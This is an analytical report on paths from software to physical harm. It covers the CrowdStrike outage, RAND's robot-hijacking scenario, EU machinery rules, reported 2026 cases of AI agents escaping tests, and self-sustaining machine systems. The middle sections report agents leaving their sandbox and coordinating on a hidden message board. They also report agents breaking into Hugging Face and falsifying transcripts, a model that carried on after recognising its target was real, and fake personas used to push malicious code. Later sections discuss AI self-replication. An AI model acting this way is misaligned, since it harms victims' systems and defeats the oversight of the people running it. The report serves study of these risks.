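The error was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the template for the files had 21 fields to compare with activity on the computer, but Falcon supplied only 20 values. For months this made no difference, because every file accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. One of the new files of 19 July required a specific value in that field. When Falcon tried to read it, it went past the end of the list into memory it should not have touched, and crashed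 Windows.

The mistake had gone undetected through a stress test, 12 automated test cases and four earlier releases to customers. The automated cases could not expose it because they all accepted any value in the last field. A separate checking program approved the new file because it was written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values.

The damage in the CrowdStrike outage spread over the internet but could not be repaired remotely. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) explains that staff needed direct access to each affected computer, which took many organisations hours or even days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports briefly closed.

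Tully and colleagues also scanned the internet connections of US hospitals before, during and after the outage. They detected disruption at 759 (34 percent) of the 2,232 hospitals they had data for. They classed 239 of the 1,098 disrupted services as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing medical scans and monitoring unborn babies. Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8 percent took more than 48. The internet scans could detect only whether a service responded from outside, so they don't measure how many patients came to harm, and they may have missed workarounds at some hospitals.

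The affected devices made up less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Microsoft attributes the broad disruption to Falcon's use by organisations that run many critical services. The number of identical copies is therefore a poor guide to the harm unless we also know what depends on them.

CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, in which an update goes to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong. If the company had stopped after a first group containing 1 percent of the affected machines, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging works well against accidental faults because they tend to show up quickly. It is weaker against sabotage, since an attacker could write a program that behaves normally until every group has received it.

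### RAND's warning about robots

The CrowdStrike file made computers stop. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what a malicious update could do to robots, including self-driving cars and drones. They raise the possibility that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile user or a hostile AI.

Their most serious scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Hijacked robots and vehicles carry explosives to the area's oil and gas tanks. Other vehicles block the roads so that emergency services can't get through, and locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of US container shipping capacity.

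The scenario depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and on many robots sharing a weakness. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI might arrive and that many problems remain in building general AI models for robots. Their paper is a policy argument, with no experiment or estimate of how likely such an attack is. The phrase "a software update away" also leaves out the work of finding the weakness and getting past any protections on the update system.

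Vermeer and colleagues give design advice that does not depend on the scenario. They prefer specialised robots to general ones because a hijacker can do more with a general robot, and they compare a hacked Roomba vacuum cleaner with a hacked humanoid. They advise designers to include only the speed, strength, sensors and computing power the job requires, and to leave out arms if the robot has nothing to pick up.

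A speed limit shows why such choices should be physical where possible. A moving robot's kinetic energy is ½ × mass × speed², so a 60-kilogram robot carries 30 joules at 1 metre per second and 270 joules at 3 metres per second. If the motors can reach the higher speed and only software holds them to the lower one, a hijacker may be able to increase the robot's energy ninefold. Motors and gears that cannot exceed the lower speed on level ground prevent this.

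Vermeer and colleagues concede that the features that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. They think the benefits will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices, applied properly, could reduce those risks. They find few, if any, broad restrictions that would not hurt economic competitiveness. Bans would also be hard to enforce, because criminals would ignore them, some legitimate firms would design robots that fall outside the wording, and inspectors might not keep up with the number of robots.

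Some of the safeguards also conflict with each other. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots could accept updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, which would keep out remote attackers. But they also propose wireless receivers so that people can steer robots away from hazards or shut them down. Each receiver gives attackers another way in, and its safety depends on encryption, which is software. Requiring a cable also delays updates, including those that fix dangerous faults.

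### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law treats some software as safety equipment. The EU's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Its definition of a safety component includes software as well as physical parts. A company that sells a program separately to perform a safety function must therefore show that the program meets the rules, as the maker of a physical guard must.

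The Regulation is stricter about "self-evolving behaviour". If a safety function uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour, the manufacturer must have an independent body assess it. The manufacturer must also set limits for the safety functions in advance. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Machines must be able to log new versions of safety software, and the logs must stay available for five years after each upload.

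These rules address the weakness in AECL's safety analysis, which included hardware failures but apparently left out programming errors. They offer less protection against an attack like Triton. The Regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety software against tampering, but an intruder can still exploit a flaw that the manufacturer and the assessors missed. The Regulation also largely excludes cars and aircraft, which have their own EU rules, so it does not cover many of the vehicles in RAND's port scenario.

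### When fixed hardware limits harm

Fixed hardware protects most reliably when none of the machines the software can reach is physically able to cause the harm. For example, a heating controller cannot release chlorine in a building that has none. Hardware also protects well when a physical device blocks the dangerous state without relying on software, as the Therac-20's circuits did. Such a device still needs maintenance, and it guards only against the dangers its designers thought of.

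Fixed hardware gives much less protection when the harm comes from a machine that stops working. Nearly every powered device can be switched off, and no limit on speed or force prevents that. When hospital computers stopped working in July 2024, doctors who could not open a patient's scans had to work without them. Preventing this kind of harm takes spare equipment or staff who can do the job by hand.

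Limits on individual machines can also fail to prevent harm when many machines act together. A self-driving car that stops safely at the roadside is harmless, but several hundred that stop on the same motorway can hold up every ambulance behind them. Similarly, suppose an electric water heater draws 3 kilowatts and has a mechanical cut-out that prevents the water from boiling. A million of these heaters draw 3 gigawatts, about as much as three large nuclear reactors produce. If the same software switched them all on at once and the grid had too little reserve power, parts of it could black out. Every cut-out would still work as designed, because it responds only to the temperature of its own tank.

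## What have AI agents done to real systems so far?

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers without anyone asking them to. Most of the known cases began in security tests. In a common type of test, an agent must break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Testers usually confine the agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. They also switch off the filters that stop the public version of a model from carrying out attacks, to measure the most the model can do.

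The setting affects what each case is evidence of. An agent that gets onto the internet through a tester's mistake may treat a real company as part of the exercise. Testers who give a model internet access on purpose learn more about how it behaves when it can reach real people. Ordinary customer use, with every filter on, would be the best guide to everyday risk, but hardly any of the well-documented cases come from it.

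### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. The company did not know whose system it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents responsible were its own.

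OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the events back to May. OpenAI was training agents that it had meant to keep apart from one another and, in many cases, off the internet. Some left notes in a shared store of software packages, where other agents found them. Agents began using the store as a message board and also found a way to reach the internet through it. An alert in late June led staff to the board, but they advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, heavy agent traffic knocked the store offline. OpenAI's repairs erased the board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July, the day after tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

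Between 10 and 13 July, the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of the servers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level control of a connected cluster, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for live systems and a limited amount of internal data. Agents entered an application on Modal, another cloud platform, and by 19 July they had administrator access to a cluster inside OpenAI.

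Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but on 16 July it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected. The known damage is copied data, exposed credentials and the cost of cleanup.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' conduct for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. One agent acted as a coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active.

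The test had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read about the test online and assumed the scorer would also check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so attacking Hugging Face could not improve their scores.

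OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The accounts differ partly in emphasis, because OpenAI also says that mistaken ideas about the scorer kept agents going after they had their flags. Neither account describes an agent that set out to harm Hugging Face for its own sake. Some agents recognised that they were out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then added "Yet goal solution."

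The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts. The findings are therefore more reliable about the scale of the attack than about what any one agent was trying to do.

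Unlike the programs used by the saboteurs at Natanz and in Ukraine, these agents recruited one another. This gives some support to Karnofsky's idea that large numbers of AIs could work together against a target. But the agents also got in each other's way, and one reported that others had ignored its requests to pause. The agents also depended on OpenAI's computers. Many stopped when their test runs ended on 12 July, and OpenAI began shutting down the remaining runs a week later.

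### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The agents' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open, so the agents did not have to escape from the environment.

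In four of the six runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it carried on. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, a round-up from November, adds that the model deleted records. If so, this is one of the few cases in which an agent destroyed a victim's data.

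Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package in a public code library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them. The package sent back the company's credentials, and the model used them to go further into the company's infrastructure. It had released the package without knowing that the company existed. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's clock gave the year as 2026.

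In the remaining run, an unreleased research model failed to reach its fictional target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped only after the break-in, when its reasoning identified the company as real. Anthropic sees this as a possible sign that newer models behave better. The evidence is weak because it comes from a single run, and Anthropic warns that the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

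Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which would be a fault in the model's own aims and conduct. That is reasonable for a model that mistook a real company for a fictional one. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, although in two of its four runs the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Hindustan Times lists a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 entered another party's system and read a user's personal information.

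### AISI's tests on the open internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

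This rate is far higher than one in 23,500, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across a huge collection of tests, while AISI also counted attempts, in one hard exercise with an open connection.

In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent files directly to strangers. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used them.

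AISI has found no real-world harm from any of this, though it says some actions had limited effects. It credits the outcome largely to careful people, such as the maintainer and a member of the public who opened suspicious code only in a secure environment. AISI judges that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

The design of the exercise contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions wrongly implied that the agent could succeed only by going out of scope. The agents also had no instruction to leave real people alone. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the faults only partly explain the behaviour. AISI cannot yet say when, or how firmly, the agents' reasoning treated their targets as real.

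### Which safeguards were off

| Incident | Did the testers intend internet access? | Safeguards | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | No, the agents got past the controls | Cyber filters, the usual system instructions and automatic review were off | Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
| Anthropic's three organisations | No, a misconfiguration left it open | Misuse filters and the usual monitoring were off; safety training was in place | Anthropic, on 24 July; the earliest incidents date from April |
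| AISI's 122 runs | Yes | The developers' cyber filters were off | AISI's security monitoring, on 28 July, after three days of activity |

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught this behaviour. No outside group has confirmed this, and those safeguards would not help against an attacker who runs a model without them. When Hugging Face staff investigating the attack asked commercial models to analyse the logs, the models' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company had to use a freely downloadable model on its own machines instead.

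### False tips, visa forms and a health portal

Agents have also interfered with public services during tests unrelated to hacking. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*). It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description. According to reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, buying things and submitting anything with destructive consequences, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms.

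Anthropic's Claude submitted a false homicide tip through a police website, which marked it as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them.

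In June, an OpenAI research agent gained access to a government website connected with Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* calls the site a statistics portal. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* calls it a national healthcare database and says the agent hacked it while doing research. A statistics portal may hold only totals, while a healthcare database could hold patients' records. Neither description establishes that the agent read or changed anyone's records.

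Tribune Online also reports that a Google Gemini model broke into systems at three companies in May and that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside service in July. It attributes both to misconfigured test environments. These reports are one-line entries in a secondary list, so they are weaker evidence than the developers' own reports.

In October, the research company Trajectory Labs tested agents' persistence by asking them for the official answers to maths problems that did not exist and telling them repeatedly never to give up. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes how about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, which runs the real set of problems. In three hours, Epoch recorded 36,411 requests to a decoy address and more than 200 attempts to access its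 evaluation logs. When the researchers moved the trial to a copy of the site, some agents found their way back to the original. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this. Because the instructions pushed the agents so hard, the trial is weak evidence of what they would do on an ordinary task.

Much less is known about agents in ordinary businesses. Security specialists told ITPro, plausibly, that companies with poor monitoring might not notice an agent that deleted data or got round a control, but that doesn't show how often this happens. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counts reported incidents of lost control. Hindustan Times quotes its figure of 11.3 a day for the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Publicity after the Hugging Face attack may explain some of the rise.

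Developers have not disclosed everything about their internal use either. US congressman Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the company had not answered his question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year.

### Reaching people and machines

In these incidents, agents tried two of the routes from software to the physical world, money and people, with little success. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account and tried several ways to get the money for one, all of which failed. It finally found an email provider that did not require one. The agents that ran the café in Stockholm and the shop in San Francisco could deal with suppliers and staff because Andon Labs had put them in charge. An agent without an owner's backing has to find its own money before it can hire anyone.

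Persuasion can take an agent less effort than other methods. In AISI's exercise, the agent used messages from invented people to try to get its code approved, but the maintainer rejected the code. One refusal is weak evidence of what would happen if an agent made the same request to a thousand maintainers.

The agent hardly needed to persuade anyone to act on its false murder tip, because police officers follow up tips as part of their job, much as control-room staff respond to an alarm. If the spam filter had let the message through, officers might have spent days on it or questioned an innocent person, and the agent would have caused that physical effect by filling in one text box.

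Agents already help people operate machines with the owners' permission. Anthropic had two teams, one with Claude's help and one without, operate a four-legged robot in three phases of increasing difficulty. The main task was to get the robot to fetch a beach ball. The trial tested how much an AI model helps people control a robot they are allowed to use, not whether an agent could take over a robot it has no permission to use.

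Anthropic has also begun previewing a shared specification that lets agents operate laboratory and factory equipment, including microscopes, robotic arms and devices that handle liquids. Most such devices do not communicate with each other, and connecting them usually takes specialists weeks or months. This difficulty also hinders intruders. A common standard would reduce it, so safety would depend more on who has permission to send commands.

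### Physical damage

The 2026 disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, METR and Hugging Face contain no case of an AI agent damaging physical equipment or injuring anyone on its own. In November, Hindustan Times quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that significant losses of control were already happening, but "so far they're occurring in cyberspace". The evidence that agents have taken unauthorised digital actions includes the developers' own logs, an outside investigation and a victim's account.

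Physical damage, such as a wrecked generator, is harder to overlook than a copied database, so the lack of reported cases is some evidence that agents have not caused any. But investigators might not realise that an agent was responsible. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed the break-ins. Hugging Face worked out that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. Anthropic (2026) warns in a September threat report that AI now helps human attackers at every stage, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

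The agents also had little reason to touch machinery. They went to Hugging Face to find clues about their test, and the equipment in a pumping station would not contain any. The servers they took over there can have only small physical effects. To cause a blackout like the one in Ukraine in 2015, an agent would have to get past a utility's defences and understand its equipment. None of these incidents tested whether an agent could do that.

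## What would make a machine system self-sustaining?

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had moved from OpenAI's computers to rented servers, OpenAI would have had more trouble stopping them, but the agents would still have needed a technician whenever a power supply burnt out. The five grades of independence below differ mainly in what people still have to provide.

| Grade | What the system does | What people still supply |
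|---|---|---|
| Copying software | Copies itself and pays for rented computers | The computers, electricity and repairs, and the money it spends |
| Unattended hardware | Runs until something essential fails | Every repair and every new part |
| Stock-fed system | Repairs itself with stored and salvaged parts | Fresh supplies of the parts it cannot make |
| Self-sustaining system | Replaces every part it loses | Nothing while it runs, though people may have built it |
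| Self-sufficient system | Replaces its losses and also grows | Nothing while it runs, though people may have built it |

An autonomous hardware base must at least sustain itself. Better software does not necessarily make hardware more self-sustaining, because a program can become very good at copying itself while the machines it runs on still need technicians as much as before.

### Copying software and unattended hardware

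AISI has tested AI models on simplified versions of the steps software would have to complete to copy itself. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best success rate on 11 of these tasks rose from under 5 percent in early 2023 to over 60 percent by summer 2025. However, AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions and found them weakest at the later stages, such as keeping access to a computer. Zhou and Freeman (2026) later reported in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests at Anthropic, while small models still made mistakes when they combined the steps.

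A program that managed this outside a test would be independent of its developer, but it would still depend on the people who keep computers running. Part of its rent would pay technicians, electricity companies and chip makers. If the people who do this work died or refused the payment, the program could not get a broken cooling pump fixed, however much money it had.

Hardware can run from day to day without people, but how long it lasts unattended depends more on its essential parts than on its average ones. A hall with 10,000 chips can lose 100 of them and keep 99 percent of its capacity. But if one transformer powers all the chips, the hall stops when that transformer fails. A spare transformer that switches on automatically would keep the hall running until the spare failed too.

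### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a four-part scheme for what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. Arthur Burks completed the work after von Neumann's death and published it as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

1. The *constructor* can build any machine from a suitable description, using parts from its surroundings.
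2. The *copier* duplicates a description without carrying it out.
3. The *controller* runs the other two in the right order. It has the constructor build a new machine and the copier duplicate the description, then puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it.
4. The *description* contains the instructions for building the constructor, the copier and the controller.

Without the copier, a machine's description would have to include a complete description of itself, which would need another inside it, and so on without end. In von Neumann's scheme, the description covers only the other three parts. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier then reproduces it symbol by symbol without interpreting it. Living cells do much the same with DNA, which they translate into proteins and also copy when they divide.

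Von Neumann showed that self-copying involves no logical contradiction. But in his version with physical parts, the machine has an unlimited supply of ready-made components and only has to find and join them. Real machines contain motors, bearings and chips, which somebody has to make first.

### Closure of matter, energy and information

NASA's 1980 study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* examined that problem for a factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself from lunar soil. A factory so far from any supplier has to provide as much as possible for itself, and the study considered three kinds of closure, or self-sufficiency.

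- *Matter*: the system obtains and processes the material for all its parts, including the parts of its mines and machine tools.
- *Energy*: the system generates all the power it uses, including the power it needs to build new generators.
- *Information*: the system contains all the instructions and know-how it needs, and makes its own decisions.

Complete closure of one kind cannot make up for a gap in another. A factory with plenty of sunlight and silicon cannot make a chip without a working process. Lacking the craft that chip engineers learn by apprenticeship, which AI Impacts emphasises, would be such a gap. A more capable AI might fill it through experiments, but these would use up equipment and materials.

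Robert Freitas, who co-edited the NASA study, later surveyed the field with Ralph Merkle in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They call a machine "kinematic" only if its parts move through space as it builds. A program that copies itself within a computer's memory does not qualify, even though the memory is a physical object. By this definition, such a program does none of the work of a self-sustaining system.

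Freitas and Merkle also offer a simple way to measure how well a machine's surroundings suit it:

substrate sufficiency = share of a part in the surroundings ÷ share of that part in the machine

For example, a part might make up 1 percent of the available material by volume but 10 percent of the machine. The sufficiency for that part is the ratio of the two, 0.1. To collect enough of it for a 100-litre machine, the system would have to sort through at least 1,000 litres of material. A low ratio does not rule out self-copying, but it means more digging and sorting, and more wear on the machines that do it.

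The condition of the material matters as well as the quantity. Freitas and Merkle list the disorder of the inputs as one property of a machine's surroundings, since a robot can take a bolt from a labelled rack far more easily than from a heap of scrap. They also ask whether the machine needs fixtures, which are objects already in place that help it assemble parts. The roboticist Suthakorn's first remote-controlled self-copying machines, built from LEGO blocks, needed such fixtures.

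How independent a machine is therefore depends on where it is. Freitas and Merkle endorse Adams and Lipson's proposal to treat self-copying as a property of the relationship between a system and its environment. A robot that builds new robots from ready-made motors and batteries could multiply quickly in a well-stocked warehouse but could not copy itself in a quarry.

### The balance between building and loss

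A system that can make every part may still shrink if it makes them too slowly. Let N be the number of machines, b the number that each machine builds per year on average, and d the fraction that fail each year. Then the population changes at the rate

dN/dt = (b − d)N

The population holds steady when b equals d, grows when b is larger, and shrinks when b is smaller. Suppose a system has 1,000 robots that last five years on average, so d is 0.2 per year.

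| Robots built per robot per year (b) | What happens to the 1,000 robots |
|---|---|
| 0 | Half are left after about 3.5 years |
| 0.15 | Half are left after about 14 years |
| 0.2 | The number stays at 1,000 |
| 0.3 | The number doubles in about 7 years |

The first row describes unattended hardware. The second describes a system that builds 150 robots in its first year but loses 200. The third describes a self-sustaining system, and the last describes a self-sufficient one.

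The condition means that a robot must, on average, do enough work over its life to build one replacement. A robot that works 8,000 hours a year for five years provides 40,000 hours. If building another robot takes more than 40,000 robot-hours, the population shrinks even when closure is complete. Those hours have to cover final assembly and a share of the mining, power generation, chip-making and repairs. A system can therefore improve its balance by making robots last longer or by building them in fewer robot-hours.

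The equation treats all machines as identical, with constant rates of building and loss. A real system would contain many kinds of machine, and each kind would have to meet the condition separately. Extra robot arms cannot make up for losing the last machine that makes bearings, because without bearings the system would soon be unable to build new arms. Chance also matters when there are few machines of one kind. If the system has only two bearing machines, both might fail in the same month, even if it builds replacements quickly enough on average.

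### How long a stock lasts

Now suppose the same 1,000 robots can build replacements for themselves except for 1 kilogram of parts per robot, such as chips, and that a warehouse holds 10,000 kilograms of those parts. The stock is enough for 10,000 new robots in all. If the system only replaces its losses, it builds 200 robots a year and uses 200 kilograms, so the stock lasts 50 years:

10,000 kg ÷ (1,000 robots × 0.2 per year × 1 kg) = 50 years

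If each robot has a mass of 100 kilograms, the system makes 99 percent of its own parts by mass. How long it can run also depends on the size of the stock and the rate of use, so the closure figure is informative only alongside them. With 100 kilograms in the warehouse instead of 10,000, the stock would run out in six months, and with no stock the system could not replace any robots.

A growing population uses up the stock of parts sooner. If each robot builds 0.3 robots a year, the population rises to about 4,300, but the warehouse runs out after about 15 years. The system then can't build any more robots and loses half of those it has every 3.5 years. About 22 years after the start, it is back to 1,000 robots and still shrinking. If it had stayed at 1,000, it would still have 28 years of parts left at that point.

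Salvage makes the stock last longer. If robots can recover 80 percent of the scarce parts from failed machines, each replacement uses only 0.2 kilograms from the warehouse, and the stock lasts 250 years instead of 50. A system in a world without people might also find billions of abandoned phones, cars and computers, but a phone's chip may not fit a robot's controller. Batteries, rubber and lubricants also deteriorate in storage, so the calculation gives only an upper limit for parts that age.

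Incomplete closure therefore sets a time limit rather than causing immediate failure, which weakens the sceptics' argument from dependence in one respect. An AI that could not make chips on the day people disappeared might have decades to learn how, provided that it had enough stock and its robots could do everything else. But if the robots also could not make some cheap item, such as a seal for a hydraulic pump, and had only a year's supply, the AI would have only a year to solve that problem, even with a 50-year stock of chips.

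### Robots that absorb other robots

Robots have done a small part of the work of replacement in a laboratory. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024) describes machines that grow by absorbing parts from their surroundings and from other robots. The experiment's rules allowed a robot to get physical help only from robots made of the same components, and to be supplied only with energy and robot parts.

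Each robot consists of bar-shaped modules with a magnetic connector at each end. A module weighs 280 grams and can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres. A single module can only crawl forwards and backwards. In the main experiment, seven modules went through four steps.

1. Three modules joined to form a star, and three others formed a triangle.
2. The triangle absorbed the star and became a flat diamond with a tail.
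3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
4. The tetrahedron picked up the seventh module and used it as a walking stick, which raised its speed down a 10-degree slope by more than 66.5 percent.

In another trial, a robot replaced one of its own modules. It attached itself to a spare, the old module let go and rolled down the slope, and the robot turned itself over twice to lift the spare into place. Modules use the same routine to let go when their batteries run low. Wyder and colleagues also had a completed robot lift loose modules from above so that the modules could form a second tetrahedron. With the layout the team settled on, this worked in three of ten attempts.

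People supplied nearly everything except the movements. They built the modules from purchased components, with materials costing more than $200 per module, and charged the batteries before the modules started. In every physical experiment, an operator controlled the modules from a keyboard, sometimes by starting a pre-programmed sequence. The team also built the track and used its ledge and obstacle as fixtures. Over 37 attempts at folding the diamond, they moved and tilted the obstacle and flattened the carpet while the operator practised. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

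Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 computer simulations of 20 minutes each, with random commands, to estimate what the modules might do without an operator. The diamond with a tail appeared in 44.3 percent of them, partly because the modules started in convenient positions, but the tetrahedron never appeared. The researchers argue that it would have appeared with enough runs. That is plausible, since an operator managed to form one, but a robot that needs more than 2,000 attempts to form is likely to wear out or run down its batteries first.

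The experiment is good evidence that a machine of standard modules can exchange a part without tools. This is useful because a system with fewer kinds of part needs fewer production lines. The experiment provides no evidence about making the parts. None of the modules can produce a magnet, a motor or a battery, and they have no charging circuit. In von Neumann's terms, the modules did part of the constructor's job, while the operator was the controller and remembered the description. Wyder and colleagues say that such robots could sustain themselves "given a continued supply of robot material", which is the condition a stock-fed system depends on.

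### Cotra's self-sufficient AI population

Ajeya Cotra's January 2026 definition of self-sufficiency covers both the AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them, including chips, power plants, factories and robots. Cotra calls this whole population self-sufficient if the AIs "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" after every human suddenly died. She uses "indefinitely" to mean until they approach hard physical limits.

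She divides the work into stages. To avoid powering down, the AIs would have to operate swarms of robots that maintain power lines and buildings. At first, they could run more copies of themselves on the same chips by writing more efficient code or training smaller models to do the same work. Once those savings ran out, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power stations.

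Cotra's definition therefore requires growth, not just enough building to replace losses, although a population could grow through software for a while. She expects the AIs would eventually need new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short. They might also have to deal with their own industrial pollution and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. She concludes that they would have to make scientific discoveries far beyond what people know. Some of this also applies to a system that never grows, since even a constant number of robots wears out tools and uses up the ores that are easiest to mine.

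The definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be capable of running every power plant in a country, but if human crews still do the work and few robots exist, the AI population is not self-sufficient. Cotra accepts that the AIs might find a creative way to keep running if the crews suddenly died. She considers this dependence on installation an advantage of her definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their operations quickly once AI can handle the work. A reader who expects regulation or the cost of robots to delay automation for decades can accept the definition and still reject that prediction.

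It may also be hard to recognise when a population becomes self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which many robots are at work and people do only occasional tasks, but nobody knows how hard those people would be to replace. A factory might need a person for only one hour a month and still be unable to run for a year without that person's work.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra offers a finer scale, with three thresholds, in a later post in Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits. Each threshold depends on how a sector's output would change if either people or machines disappeared from it.

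- *Adequacy*: machines alone can produce something, however little.
- *Parity*: removing the AIs would slow the sector down more than removing the people.
- *Supremacy*: removing the people would raise the sector's productivity.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because machines cannot run a farm without people. Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90 percent without modern machinery, but by 100 percent without people. Chess has reached supremacy, because a human partner only slows a good chess program down. Cotra applies the scale mainly to AI research and to what she calls AI production, which covers everything needed to build and run AI systems, including chips, chip factories and their equipment, and power plants.

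AI agents could reach adequacy, the point where they can keep AI research going without humans, before anyone notices. Cotra suspects that if they had to take over all AI research today, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, but is not certain. A company could find out only by sending all its researchers away, and it has no reason to do that while those researchers still greatly speed up the work.

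AI production is the sector that matters most for a system that has to outlast people, and adequacy there would not be enough. Suppose people and machines together produce 100 units of equipment a year, and 20 units wear out. If machines alone could produce 2 units a year, the sector would be adequate but would still shrink, because it would lose ten times as much as it made. Parity would not be enough either. Output might fall to 10 units without people and to 5 without AI, which meets the definition of parity, but 10 new units would not replace the 20 that wear out.

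The sector becomes self-sustaining only when machines alone can produce at least the 20 units that wear out, in the right mix of parts. That point comes after adequacy and may come before or after parity, depending on how quickly the equipment wears out. Cotra places supremacy in AI production far beyond bare self-sufficiency, because machines would by then outperform people at practically any physical task with a measurable result.

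### Yamakawa's list of 21 technologies

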